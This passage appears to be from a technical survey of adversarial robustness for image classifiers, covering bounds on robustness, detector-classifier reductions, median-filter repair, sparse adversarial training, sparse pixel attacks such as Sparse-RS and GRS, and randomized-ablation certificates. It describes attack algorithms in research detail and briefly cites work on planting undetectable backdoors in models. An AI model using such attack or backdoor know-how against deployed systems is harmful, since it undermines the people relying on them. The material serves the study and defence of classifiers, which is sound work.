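*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument on the sphere to any class of data that takes up enough space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give the bound in a form that shows what "enough" means. A random point of the class is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a point that is, with probability at least

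$$1 - \alpha\beta\, e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest density the class reaches, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends only on the dimension. With $n = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponential is about one in 4.7 million. If the class is spread thinly, the bound then implies that nearly every point is vulnerable. If $\alpha\beta$ exceeds about 4.7 million, the lower bound on the probability is negative and the theorem gives no information. A class that fills only a tiny part of the sphere can easily be this dense, and photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images.

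Pal and colleagues prove that robustness requires data to be crowded into a small volume. Suppose a classifier withstands every change of L2 length up to $\varepsilon$, except on a small share of the data. Then at least one class must have nearly all its probability inside a region whose volume is at most a fraction $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ of the volume the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, this holds for all of them.

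The proof concerns inputs that are safe from attack, meaning those more than $\varepsilon$ inside the region of their class. As in Madan and colleagues' high-dimensional boxes, nearly all of that region's volume is in a thin outer layer, so the safe inputs must fit in the small remainder. For 3,072 dimensions, with images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the remainder is less than one part in 20 trillion of the region's volume.

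A robust classifier may not exist even if each class is concentrated in a small region, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if the regions of different classes are also far enough apart. Their proof is for L2 distance, but the idea also works when distance is the number of pixels that differ. Suppose each class has a region that contains nearly all its images, and hardly any cat image lies within two pixels of the dog region. A classifier can then answer "cat" for everything within one pixel of the cat region, and "dog" for everything within one pixel of the dog region. A cat image with one pixel changed could be within one pixel of both regions only if the original was within two pixels of the dog region, which is rare.

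Changing two pixels would presumably turn few photographs of cats into photographs of dogs, so a classifier that resists nearly all one-pixel attacks almost certainly exists. The theorem does not provide a way to build it from a limited set of training images, or guarantee that it would run fast enough to use.

Two papers construct robust classifiers for the concentric spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the fact that random points on one sphere are all about $\sqrt{2}$ times the radius apart. Shifting a test point slightly barely changes these distances, so a classifier built on them is robust except on an exponentially small part of each sphere. This agrees with the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, which allows errors to be far from typical points when errors are very rare. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy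 one* (2019) turns an accurate classifier into a provably robust one, though only against smaller changes than the best possible classifier could withstand.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to reject an altered image than to classify it correctly. In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses.

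The theorem turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

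To see why this works, suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it refuses, the search in step 2 must succeed, since $x$ itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

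so the detector's label for $x'$ is also correct.

The proof relies only on the triangle inequality, which also holds when distance is the number of changed pixels. A detector robust to any two-pixel change therefore yields a classifier robust to any one-pixel change. A detector robust only to one-pixel changes yields no useful classifier guarantee, because the only image within half a pixel of a given image is that image itself. If the classifier searched all images within one pixel of $\hat{x}$ anyway, it might find one that is two pixels from the original, where the detector's guarantee does not apply.

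Tramèr modeled the proof on error-correcting codes, which have the same gap between detecting and correcting errors. If a sender transmits each bit twice and the receiver gets 01, the receiver can tell that a bit flipped but not whether the sender transmitted 00 or 11. With three copies, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, or correct one.

Step 2 makes the classifier slow. For L2 changes to a neural network's input, the search is an intractable optimisation problem. For one-pixel changes, the search is finite, but a CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion possible alterations. At 10,000 detector runs per second, searching them all for a single rejected image could take 20 days. A grey image of a handwritten digit has about 200,000 possible alterations, which would take 20 seconds.

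Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it is classified differently. The paper states this for any metric, which is too broad, because the proof needs a point halfway between the original and the altered image. Images that differ in only one pixel have no such point, although images that differ in two pixels do. If the result held for one-pixel changes, every accurate classifier would yield a one-pixel detector, since no other image lies within half a pixel of the original.

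The reduction is mainly useful for checking claims. One detector's reported results implied 75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 changes of up to 2.9. By the reduction, this implied a slow classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best of the time, mainly because most evaluations had used only fixed attacks ("Detectors that judge one input at a time" covers how detectors perform against informed attackers). A slow classifier that robust may be possible, but Tramèr argues that training data, rather than computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the reduction needs no additional training data.

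Results for provable methods agree well with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best provable accuracy was 39 per cent for a classifier at 4/255 and 37 per cent for a detector at 8/255. Research on provable detection continues. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies the rejection of some adversarial examples within an L2 budget. "Certificates and exact verification for few-pixel changes" covers proofs for particular images.

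The reduction does not apply to detectors of adversarial patches, because the size of a contiguous patch does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It also does not apply to batch tests, which raise an alarm about a whole set of images and need not identify the altered ones. It therefore gives no reason to doubt the high detection rates of feature-based batch tests.

The theorem also has little bearing on weaker attackers, because it defines robustness by the worst case. Suppose a detector misses only one in a billion of the possible one-pixel alterations that fool the classifier on some image. If all 17 billion alterations fooled the classifier, about 17 would get past the detector, and the image would count as undefended. Yet an attacker who tried 40,400 alterations at random, the most that Su and colleagues' search allows, would have only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of finding one of the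 17. A cleverer search would do better, but its target would still be very rare. An operator facing attackers with limited queries may reasonably value a detector that fails the worst-case definition.

### Inputs that no feasible test can recognise

Cryptographers use a game to define when no efficient test can tell two distributions apart. A sender flips a coin to choose one of the two distributions and draws an input from it, and a program guesses which distribution the input came from. If the program is right with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, its advantage is $\gamma$. The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no program within a given limit on computation has more than a tiny advantage.

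*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a weakness in it that no feasible inspection will reveal.

That result concerns tampering with the model. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask when the inputs themselves can be undetectable. In their setting, an attacker sends a batch of inputs to a defender, who answers them and may raise an alarm. They prove that every classification task that a program of limited size can learn admits at least one of three things:

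- a defence, meaning a classifier that either keeps its error rate low on whatever the attacker sends or raises an alarm, and rarely raises one on ordinary batches;
- a watermark, which is a secret set of inputs that lets the trainer of a model recognise copies of it;
- a transferable attack, whose inputs cause errors in every defender within the budget and are computationally indistinguishable from ordinary data.

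The proof treats the contest as a game with finitely many moves, one for each program of the permitted size. Such a game has an equilibrium, and the payoff at that equilibrium determines which of the three exists. As a rule of thumb, a defender needs about the square of the attacker's computing effort to build a defence, where one exists.

Głuch and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that a transferable attack exists for a task based on encryption, even against defenders with more computing power than the attacker. A defender may still answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly, because if defenders can learn the task to an error rate of 1 per cent, the definition of a transferable attack only requires an error rate above 2 per cent on those inputs. The task also differs from ordinary classification in that an input can have several valid answers.

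Some tasks have been proved safe. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way; for straight lines through the centre of a plane, it is 2. If the correct labelling belongs to a family whose VC dimension grows no faster than the size of the input, a defence of manageable size exists against all attackers, even those with unlimited computing power. Any task with a transferable attack contains a pair of distributions that are easy to sample, far apart in total variation and computationally indistinguishable. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography, so the task must be computationally hard in a strong sense.

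*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) removes the watermark from the list. It proves that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence when one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. It also constructs a true classification task with a transferable attack under a weaker assumption, that secure public-key encryption exists.

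The guarantees are stronger than before but still uneven. At one setting of the parameters, the attack causes errors on at least 21 per cent of its inputs, and any defender flags attacked and ordinary batches at rates that differ by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 58 in the earlier argument. If the task has a defence instead, the same setting guarantees only that either the error rate stays below 54 per cent or the two flag rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. An operator would need an enormous number of inputs to notice such a difference.

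In generative tasks, a question can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks have neither an attack nor a defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. On such a task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can succeed where every fixed, published model fails. This is a formal argument for using more computation on suspicious inputs, although the proof covers only a specially built task.

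None of these papers shows that a transferable attack exists for recognising objects in photographs, and one-pixel images are unlikely to provide one. Such an attack has to fool every defender within the budget, including one that first replaces isolated outlying pixels. Its inputs also have to go undetected by every feasible test, including a comparison of each pixel with its neighbours. People, moreover, still recognise the ship or the dog after one pixel has changed. Tramèr points out that some efficient natural process must therefore achieve this robustness, and a defender with the resources to imitate it would not be fooled.

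## Filters, pixel repair and training against sparse changes

A defender who expects one wrong pixel can repair the image before the classifier processes it, or train the classifier so that a few wrong pixels affect its output less. Repair takes little computation and suits a single altered pixel. Training takes a lot of computation, but researchers have measured how well it works against attackers who have access to the network itself and may change 20 pixels or more.

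### Median filters

A median filter replaces each value in an image with the median of the 3 by 3 window around it, separately for each colour. Take the pixel from the earlier example, whose red value an attacker raised from 101 to 234:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 98 & 102 & 100\\ 103 & 234 & 99\\ 100 & 101 & 102\end{pmatrix}$$

The nine values in order are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102, 103 and 234. The median is the fifth value, 101, so the filter restores the original value. The neighbouring pixels hardly change, because one outlier barely moves the median in a smooth area.

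The filter also removes real detail. A dark line one pixel wide supplies only three of the nine values in each window along it, so the filter erases the line. In a 32 by 32 photograph, a bird's leg may be no wider than that. The filter also clips corners, because the corner pixel of a bright square has only four bright values in its window. In tests by Song and colleagues, feature squeezing, which includes such a filter, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points. Their attacks changed all pixels slightly and did not account for the filter, so the accuracy they measured under attack is little evidence of how well the filter handles one-pixel changes.

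Changing a single pixel can still alter the output of a 3×3 median filter at an edge. Suppose a window holds four values of 200 and five of 40, so its median is 40. Raising one of the 40s to 200 moves the median to 200. The altered pixel belongs to nine windows, so several filtered pixels may change at once if those windows are equally balanced. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for such places by running differential evolution on the filter and classifier together, since the search needs no gradients. The filter still restricts a one-pixel attack, because the new median has to lie between values already in the window. A five-pixel attack can avoid this limit, because five altered values are a majority of the window and can set its median to any colour.

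### Repairing only suspicious pixels

A gentler method replaces a pixel only if it differs from the median of its neighbours by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 60 levels, it would repair the pixel above, which is off by 133.5, and leave most low-contrast lines and corners unchanged. An attacker who knew the threshold would keep the difference below 60. The five-pixel variant by Su and colleagues changed values by 15 to 23 levels on average, so this method would miss nearly all of its changes. Morshed and colleagues list selective pixel recovery among the priorities for future research.

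Patch-based denoising finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and combines them, so it can rebuild a brick with a stray dot from other bricks. However, the dot can interfere with the search. If two 3 by 3 patches are identical except for one value that differs by 133, their root-mean-square difference is $133/\sqrt{9} \approx 44$, the same as if every value differed by 44. A denoiser that compares patches this way may reject the best match. Ignoring the largest difference in each comparison would avoid this problem but would also produce some false matches.

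### Detectors built for one-pixel attacks

OPA2D, by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, and a variational autoencoder used by Alatalo and colleagues specifically target one-pixel attacks. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from that code. If it has trained only on clean images, it should reproduce an isolated dot poorly, so the dot should stand out when a detector subtracts the rebuilt image from the input.

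As with the local residuals in "How far a one-pixel change moves the input distribution", the detector should score an image by its largest error at any single pixel, because an average over all pixels would hide a single changed pixel. The operator can then repair the pixel with that error.

Fine detail that the autoencoder fails to reproduce will cause false alarms, just as fine detail causes false repairs in a median filter. An attacker with a copy of the detector can discard every candidate pixel that triggers it, so these detectors, like others that examine one input at a time, should work best on images that are already hard to attack.

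### Training on the worst pixels

Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it learns. For a budget of $k$ pixels, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_0 \le k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum stands for the most damaging change to $k$ pixels. No one can compute it exactly for a large network, so the training needs an attack that finds a good approximation in a few steps. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, built one by splitting the problem into colours and positions:

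1. The attack gives every pixel a random colour change and every position a random score.
2. It applies the colour changes at the $k$ positions with the highest scores.
3. It runs the network and uses the gradient to adjust both the colours and the scores, then returns to step 2.
4. If the same $k$ positions stay on top for several rounds without success, it draws new scores.

In one version, step 3 adjusts only the colours of the $k$ chosen pixels. In the other, it adjusts the colours of all pixels, so that a newly chosen pixel already has a useful colour.

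Zhong and Liu used 20 such rounds per training batch in two methods. Sparse adversarial training (sAT) minimises the loss on the attacked images, as in the formula above. The second method, sTRADES, minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\bigr),$$

where KL measures how far the class probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean one, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The network learns the correct answer from clean images and learns from the attacked ones to keep its answer stable.

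To measure the result, they combined both versions of sparse PGD with a random search called Sparse-RS to form sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). Each attack gets 10,000 rounds, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all three attacks fail. The sparse PGD attacks have full access to the trained network, while Sparse-RS needs only its outputs. The results below are for CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 93.9 per cent.

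| Pixels changed | Ordinary, attacked | sAT, clean | sAT, attacked | sTRADES, clean | sTRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 86.4% | 57.4% | 89.8% | 71.6% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 80.9% | 37.6% | 90.3% | 63.7% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 84.5% | 36.2% | 89.8% | 61.7% |

sTRADES thus seems to protect most images from an attack that always defeats the ordinary network, while lowering clean accuracy by about four points. Both methods train against attacks that change more pixels than the test allows. When training and testing both allowed 20 pixels, sTRADES reached only 34.0 per cent. Training with 120 pixels gave the 61.7 per cent in the table, and training with 200 gave 55.5 per cent.

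Nobody tested these networks with a single altered pixel. The smallest budget was five pixels, in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which attacked 1,000 images with a new method described below. On the sAT network, 71.2 per cent of images survived with five pixels altered, 57.3 per cent with ten and 45.9 per cent with fifteen. On an ordinary network, 20.6 per cent survived sAA with three pixels altered and 5.7 per cent with five. Extra pixels therefore keep helping the attacker against a hardened network after they have stopped helping against an ordinary one.

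This also makes monitoring easier. If an attacker needs 20 pixels instead of one, with the same average colour change per pixel, the Euclidean distance from the original grows from about 0.9 to 4.0, and a detector of local outliers has 20 altered pixels to find.

### Why sparse training is unstable

Running twenty rounds of attack for every batch makes training slow. Fast methods use a single round, which often works for dense changes. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried one-round sAT against sparse changes, and sAA defeated the resulting network on every image.

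The failure is called catastrophic overfitting, because the network learns to withstand only the weak attack it trains on. In one case, the network correctly classified 77.5 per cent of clean images but 90.4 per cent of images altered by the one-round attack. The attack uses the correct label to choose its pixels, so the network had probably learnt to recognise the label from the pattern of altered pixels.

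With dense changes, such a network often fails when the same change is scaled down. Zhong and colleagues scaled down the sparse changes, and accuracy never fell below 69.1 per cent. The one-round attack had chosen almost entirely different pixels from sAA, so the problem was the positions of the changes rather than their sizes. Training on more pixels increases the chance of including the right ones, but it also made the one-round training erratic and reduced clean accuracy to 32.5 per cent with 120 pixels.

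Positions cause trouble because they change abruptly. Suppose that altering pixel A raises the loss to 2.00 and altering pixel B raises it to 1.99. A tiny update to the network can reverse their order, and the next training step then uses an image altered in a different place. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound on how much the gradient of the training loss can change between two settings of the parameters:

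$$\|\nabla L_k(\theta_1)-\nabla L_k(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4C.$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss under the worst change, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst changes for the two settings, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants that describe how smooth the network is. As the two settings approach each other, the first term vanishes but the others might not. With a budget of 120 pixels, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ can be up to 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 3.5 for dense changes of 8/255.

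This argument does not explain the result for a single pixel. Two one-pixel changes can be at most $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, apart, which is a smaller maximum than for dense changes. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that even with one pixel, the gradients from a one-round and a 10,000-round attack differed by 15.8, while the corresponding gaps for three kinds of dense training were all below 0.001. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sparse network had overfitted during one-round training and the dense networks had not. The large gap may therefore be partly a result of the overfitting rather than its cause.

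Their remedy is to smooth the loss. Soft labels replace a label such as "certainly a cat" with a running average of the network's earlier predictions, and a mixed loss gives some weight to clean images. Adding random noise to the training images also helps. Soft labels matter most. Used alone, they reached 29.3 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 2.6 per cent for the mixed loss alone. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered pixels, again measured with sAA.

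| Training method | Clean | Attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 rounds | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sAT with soft labels, 20 rounds | 80.4% | 55.5% | 5 h 24 min |
| sTRADES, 20 rounds | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise, 20 rounds | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise, one round | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The one-round version is clearly faster, but its gain in protection over the original sTRADES is less convincing, since it raises accuracy under attack by 1.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.3. An operator who expects few attacks would do better with the older network. The trade-off was much better on a collection of traffic signs with 12 altered pixels, where soft labels and noise raised the robust accuracy of 20-round sAT from 43.2 to 77.6 per cent and clean accuracy stayed at 98.4 per cent.

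### Measured robustness depends on the attack

These robustness figures are upper limits, because a better attack may succeed on images where sAA failed. An earlier method of sparse training produced figures that were much too high. It used PGD$_0$, a simpler adaptation of projected gradient descent to a pixel budget. With 20 altered pixels, two networks trained this way withstood PGD$_0$ on 56.0 and 61.1 per cent of images, but withstood sAA on only 2.4 and 4.5 per cent.

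Sparse PGD also overestimates the robustness of networks trained against it. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it leaves 75 to 84 per cent of images unbroken on the sAT and sTRADES networks, while Sparse-RS leaves 35 to 61 per cent. Sparse-RS starts with $k$ random pixels, swaps some of them for others with random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if it improves the attack, as measured by the loss. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

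The new attack in that paper, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines the two. It works much like Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to make better guesses:

- It favours new pixels where the gradient predicts a large effect, but follows this ranking only loosely.
- It tends to drop the chosen pixels that seem to contribute least, and follows this ranking more closely.
- It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient recommends.
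- It keeps a swap only if the network's actual output improves for the attacker, and does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted some swap.

The table gives the share of images that each attack failed to break, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sparse PGD column uses the better of its two versions.

| Network and budget | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
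| sAT, 20 pixels | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES, 20 pixels | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ResNet trained against L-infinity changes, 20 pixels | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| ResNet trained against L2 changes, 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| XCiT transformer on ImageNet, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Neither older attack is best in every setting, so sAA runs both. GRS came within one point of sAA or beat it in 17 of 18 main settings. The exception is the L2-trained network in the table. GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight settings, and it needs 3 units of computation per image, compared with up to 7 for sAA. The 0.4-point difference on the sAT network could easily be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 results for GRS come from a single random seed, although three runs of a close variant gave similar results.

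Attacks still find more failures when they search for longer. A variant of GRS with 23,000 rounds instead of 10,000 lowered the figure for sTRADES to 55.3 per cent.

Zhong and Liu's own experiments with patches suggest that the true figure is lower still. They let an attacker repaint two 3 by 3 patches, at most 18 pixels in total. An attacker free to change any 20 pixels could make the same changes, so an ideal 20-pixel attack must do at least as well. The patches reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 46.7 per cent, 15 points below its accuracy under sAA with 20 freely chosen pixels.

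On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the sAT network was still 61.2 per cent accurate when sAA attacked it with 200 freely chosen pixels. It was only 10.0 per cent accurate against two 10 by 10 patches, which also contain at most 200 pixels. The clean accuracies match in both comparisons, so the networks are presumably the same. Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as a weakness against kinds of change that were absent from the networks' training. But the patches are within the pixel budget, so the results also mean that sAA greatly overstated the networks' robustness to freely chosen pixels.

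The patches probably succeed because they make the search easier. There are about 400,000 ways to place two 3 by 3 patches on a CIFAR-10 image, but more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels. A single altered pixel has only 1,024 possible positions, so measurements of one-pixel robustness should be much more reliable. The newer networks with soft labels may have the same hidden weakness, because their figures of 63.0 and 65.5 per cent also come from sAA with freely placed pixels. Only a proof can give a lower limit on robustness (see "Certificates and exact verification for few-pixel changes").

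### Why gradients and random search disagree

A gradient gives a linear estimate of the effect of a small change. The estimate stays close for dense attacks, which move each value by a few levels, but it can be far off for a sparse attack, which may move a value from one end of its range to the other.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, and the attack succeeds when it falls below zero. Suppose the margin initially falls at a rate of 2 as one grey pixel gets brighter, and this rate can change by up to 10 per unit of brightness. For a change of size $v$, a straight-line estimate predicts a fall of $2v$, with an error of at most $10v^2/2$. At $v = 8/255$, the predicted fall is 0.063 and the error is at most 0.005. At $v = 0.5$, the predicted fall is 1.0 but the error can reach 1.25, so the change could raise the margin instead of lowering it.

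Sparse PGD moves to its next candidate even if the loss gets worse, so bad predictions from the gradient can lead it away from a successful attack. Sparse-RS avoids this problem because it checks the actual loss and never accepts a worse candidate. However, it makes many unnecessary queries when the gradient would have identified the right pixels, as on the XCiT transformer.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* quantifies the value of checking candidates in a simplified model of an image with 1,024 pixels. Fifty of the pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 and needs ten of those to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every candidate succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. A search that also guesses blindly but keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it can collect the helpful pixels one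 at a time.

The gradient is misleading on the sAT and sTRADES networks. The correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was −0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES. Both networks were trained against sparse PGD, and a network can resist that attack by making its own gradients misleading. When GRS had to accept every candidate, the share of images it failed to break on sTRADES rose from 58.0 to 87.2 per cent. It is still unclear why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES, since all the measurements of single changes suggest that the gradient should not help.

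The smoother training by Zhong and colleagues seems to have made the gradient more useful. On the one-round network with soft labels and noise, sparse PGD left 67.2 per cent of images unbroken and Sparse-RS left 65.4 per cent. The gap is about two points, compared with about 20 for the original sTRADES, which makes it less likely that the network only appears robust because gradient-based attacks miss its weaknesses.

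### Training against dense changes

Networks trained only on dense changes gain some protection against sparse ones. The ranges below come from Zhong and Liu's tests with sAA on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Robust to 10 pixels | Robust to 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity changes up to 8/255 | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 changes up to 0.5 | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
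| L1 changes up to 12 | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse changes, sAT and sTRADES | 57.4–71.6% | 36.2–61.7% |

Since one pixel adds at most 3 to the sum of all changes (the L1 distance), an L1 budget of 12 covers every possible change to four pixels. A one-pixel attack is therefore always within the budget these networks were trained on. It usually exceeds the other two dense budgets, because its average Euclidean length is 0.90 and it changes individual values by much more than 8/255. However, L1 training lowered accuracy on clean images to 76.2 and 80.7 per cent.

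Zhong and Liu tested their sparse-trained networks on rows and patches but not on dense changes. There is no general reason to expect a defense against sparse changes to protect against dense ones. A median filter, for example, removes a lone bright pixel from a smooth area, but if an attacker raises every value in a window by 8 levels, the median also rises by 8 and the filter doesn't remove the change.

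## Certificates and exact verification for few-pixel changes

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a classifier's answer on a given image. Unlike a test with known attacks, it rules out every attack within that limit. It also holds regardless of the input distribution, so no monitor has to judge whether the altered image looks ordinary.

The most direct way to get a certificate is to try every possible change. A defender who can classify a million images per second would need almost five hours to check all 17 billion one-pixel variants ($1{,}024 \times 256^3$) of a single CIFAR-10 photograph. With two altered pixels, there are 523,776 pairs of positions and $256^6$ combinations of colours, so the same check would take nearly five million years. Practical methods must therefore rule out many changes at once. They either build a classifier on which no single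 pixel has much influence, or calculate limits on an ordinary network's outputs.

### Voting on copies with most pixels removed

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, build such a classifier from a vote. To classify an image with $d$ pixels, the system

1. makes a copy that keeps $m$ randomly chosen pixels and removes the rest;
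2. runs the copy through a network trained on images with pixels removed in this way, and records the answer as one vote;
3. repeats this 10,000 times and returns the class with the most votes.

The network has to distinguish a removed pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore give each pixel six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), while a removed pixel is all zeros.

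An altered pixel can affect only the copies that keep it. If each copy keeps 75 of 1,024 pixels, any given pixel appears in 7.3 per cent of the possible copies. In the worst case, the attacker turns all of those votes against the correct class. If "cat" has more than 57.3 per cent of the votes on the clean image, it keeps its majority whichever pixel the attacker changes and whatever the new colour.

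The same reasoning works for $k$ altered pixels. Copies that keep none of them are identical before and after the attack, so no class can gain or lose more than the share of copies that keep at least one:

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{d}{m}.$$

The answer is safe if the leading class has a vote share above $0.5 + \Delta$. With 75 pixels kept, seven altered pixels give $\Delta = 0.414$, so the leading class needs more than 91.4 per cent of the votes. With ten altered pixels, $\Delta$ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote is not enough to guarantee that the answer is safe.

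Requiring a majority is stricter than necessary. One altered pixel can lower the vote share for "cat" by at most 7.3 points and raise a rival's by at most 7.3. If no other class had more than 20 per cent of the votes, "cat" would therefore need only about 35 per cent to stay ahead. Levine and Feizi still use the majority rule in their experiments because it requires estimating only one vote share.

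There are too many possible copies to try them all, so the system calculates a lower limit on the true share from its sample. At 95 per cent confidence, "cat" needs about 58.1 per cent of 10,000 sampled votes to show a true share above 57.3 per cent, or about 65 per cent if only 100 copies are sampled. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, with up to a 5 per cent chance of error. When Levine and Feizi raised the confidence to 99.9 per cent and the sample to 100,000 copies, the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

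### How many pixels to keep

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of all test images have a correct and certified answer. The last column is calculated from the formula for $\Delta$, assuming a unanimous vote.

| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Copies one pixel can affect | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
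|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 6 pixels | 27 pixels |
| 50 | 74.2% | 4.9% | 7 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 75 | 78.3% | 7.3% | 7 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 100 | 80.9% | 9.8% | 6 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 125 | 83.3% | 12.2% | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 150 | 85.2% | 14.6% | 4 pixels | 4 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate but also gives each altered pixel more influence. With 100 or more pixels kept, at least half of the test images have the largest certificate the formula allows, so a better network could not raise the median.

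All of these classifiers are less accurate than the unprotected ResNet-18, which classifies 93.0 per cent of clean images correctly. But the version that keeps 75 pixels is guaranteed, up to the statistical error, to withstand any seven-pixel change on at least half of all images. By comparison, Network in Network classified about 57 per cent of images correctly after a single one-pixel search by Su and colleagues, and a better search could only lower that figure.

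A defender worried about only one altered pixel could keep many more pixels in each copy. If each copy keeps 300, one altered pixel affects 29.3 per cent of the copies, so a vote share above 79.3 per cent would be enough to certify the prediction. Levine and Feizi did not test more than 150 kept pixels on CIFAR-10, so the accuracy at 300 is unknown.

On MNIST, keeping 45 of 784 pixels gave 96.7 per cent accuracy and a median certificate of eight pixels. An attack on 275 of the digits changed a median of 31 pixels. The true figure lies between the two, because the attack may have missed smaller changes and the certificate assumes every affected copy votes for the same wrong class. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels but lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 61.0 per cent.

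Removing pixels outright works better than replacing them with random colours, which a method by Lee and colleagues did at about the same time. With random replacement, the network has no way to distinguish genuine colours from random ones. The median certificate on MNIST was eight pixels with removal, compared with four with replacement.

Jia and colleagues later derived nearly tight guarantees for randomized ablation and extended them to classifiers that return several likely classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd replaced the random copies with a fixed division of the pixels among separate networks, so that each pixel influences exactly one vote. Suppose 40 of 64 networks vote "cat" and 15 vote "dog". Each altered pixel can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which shortens the lead of 25 by at most two. After 12 altered pixels, "cat" is still ahead by at least one vote. Computing this guarantee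 takes 64 network runs instead of 10,000 and involves no sampling error.

### Bounds for an ordinary network

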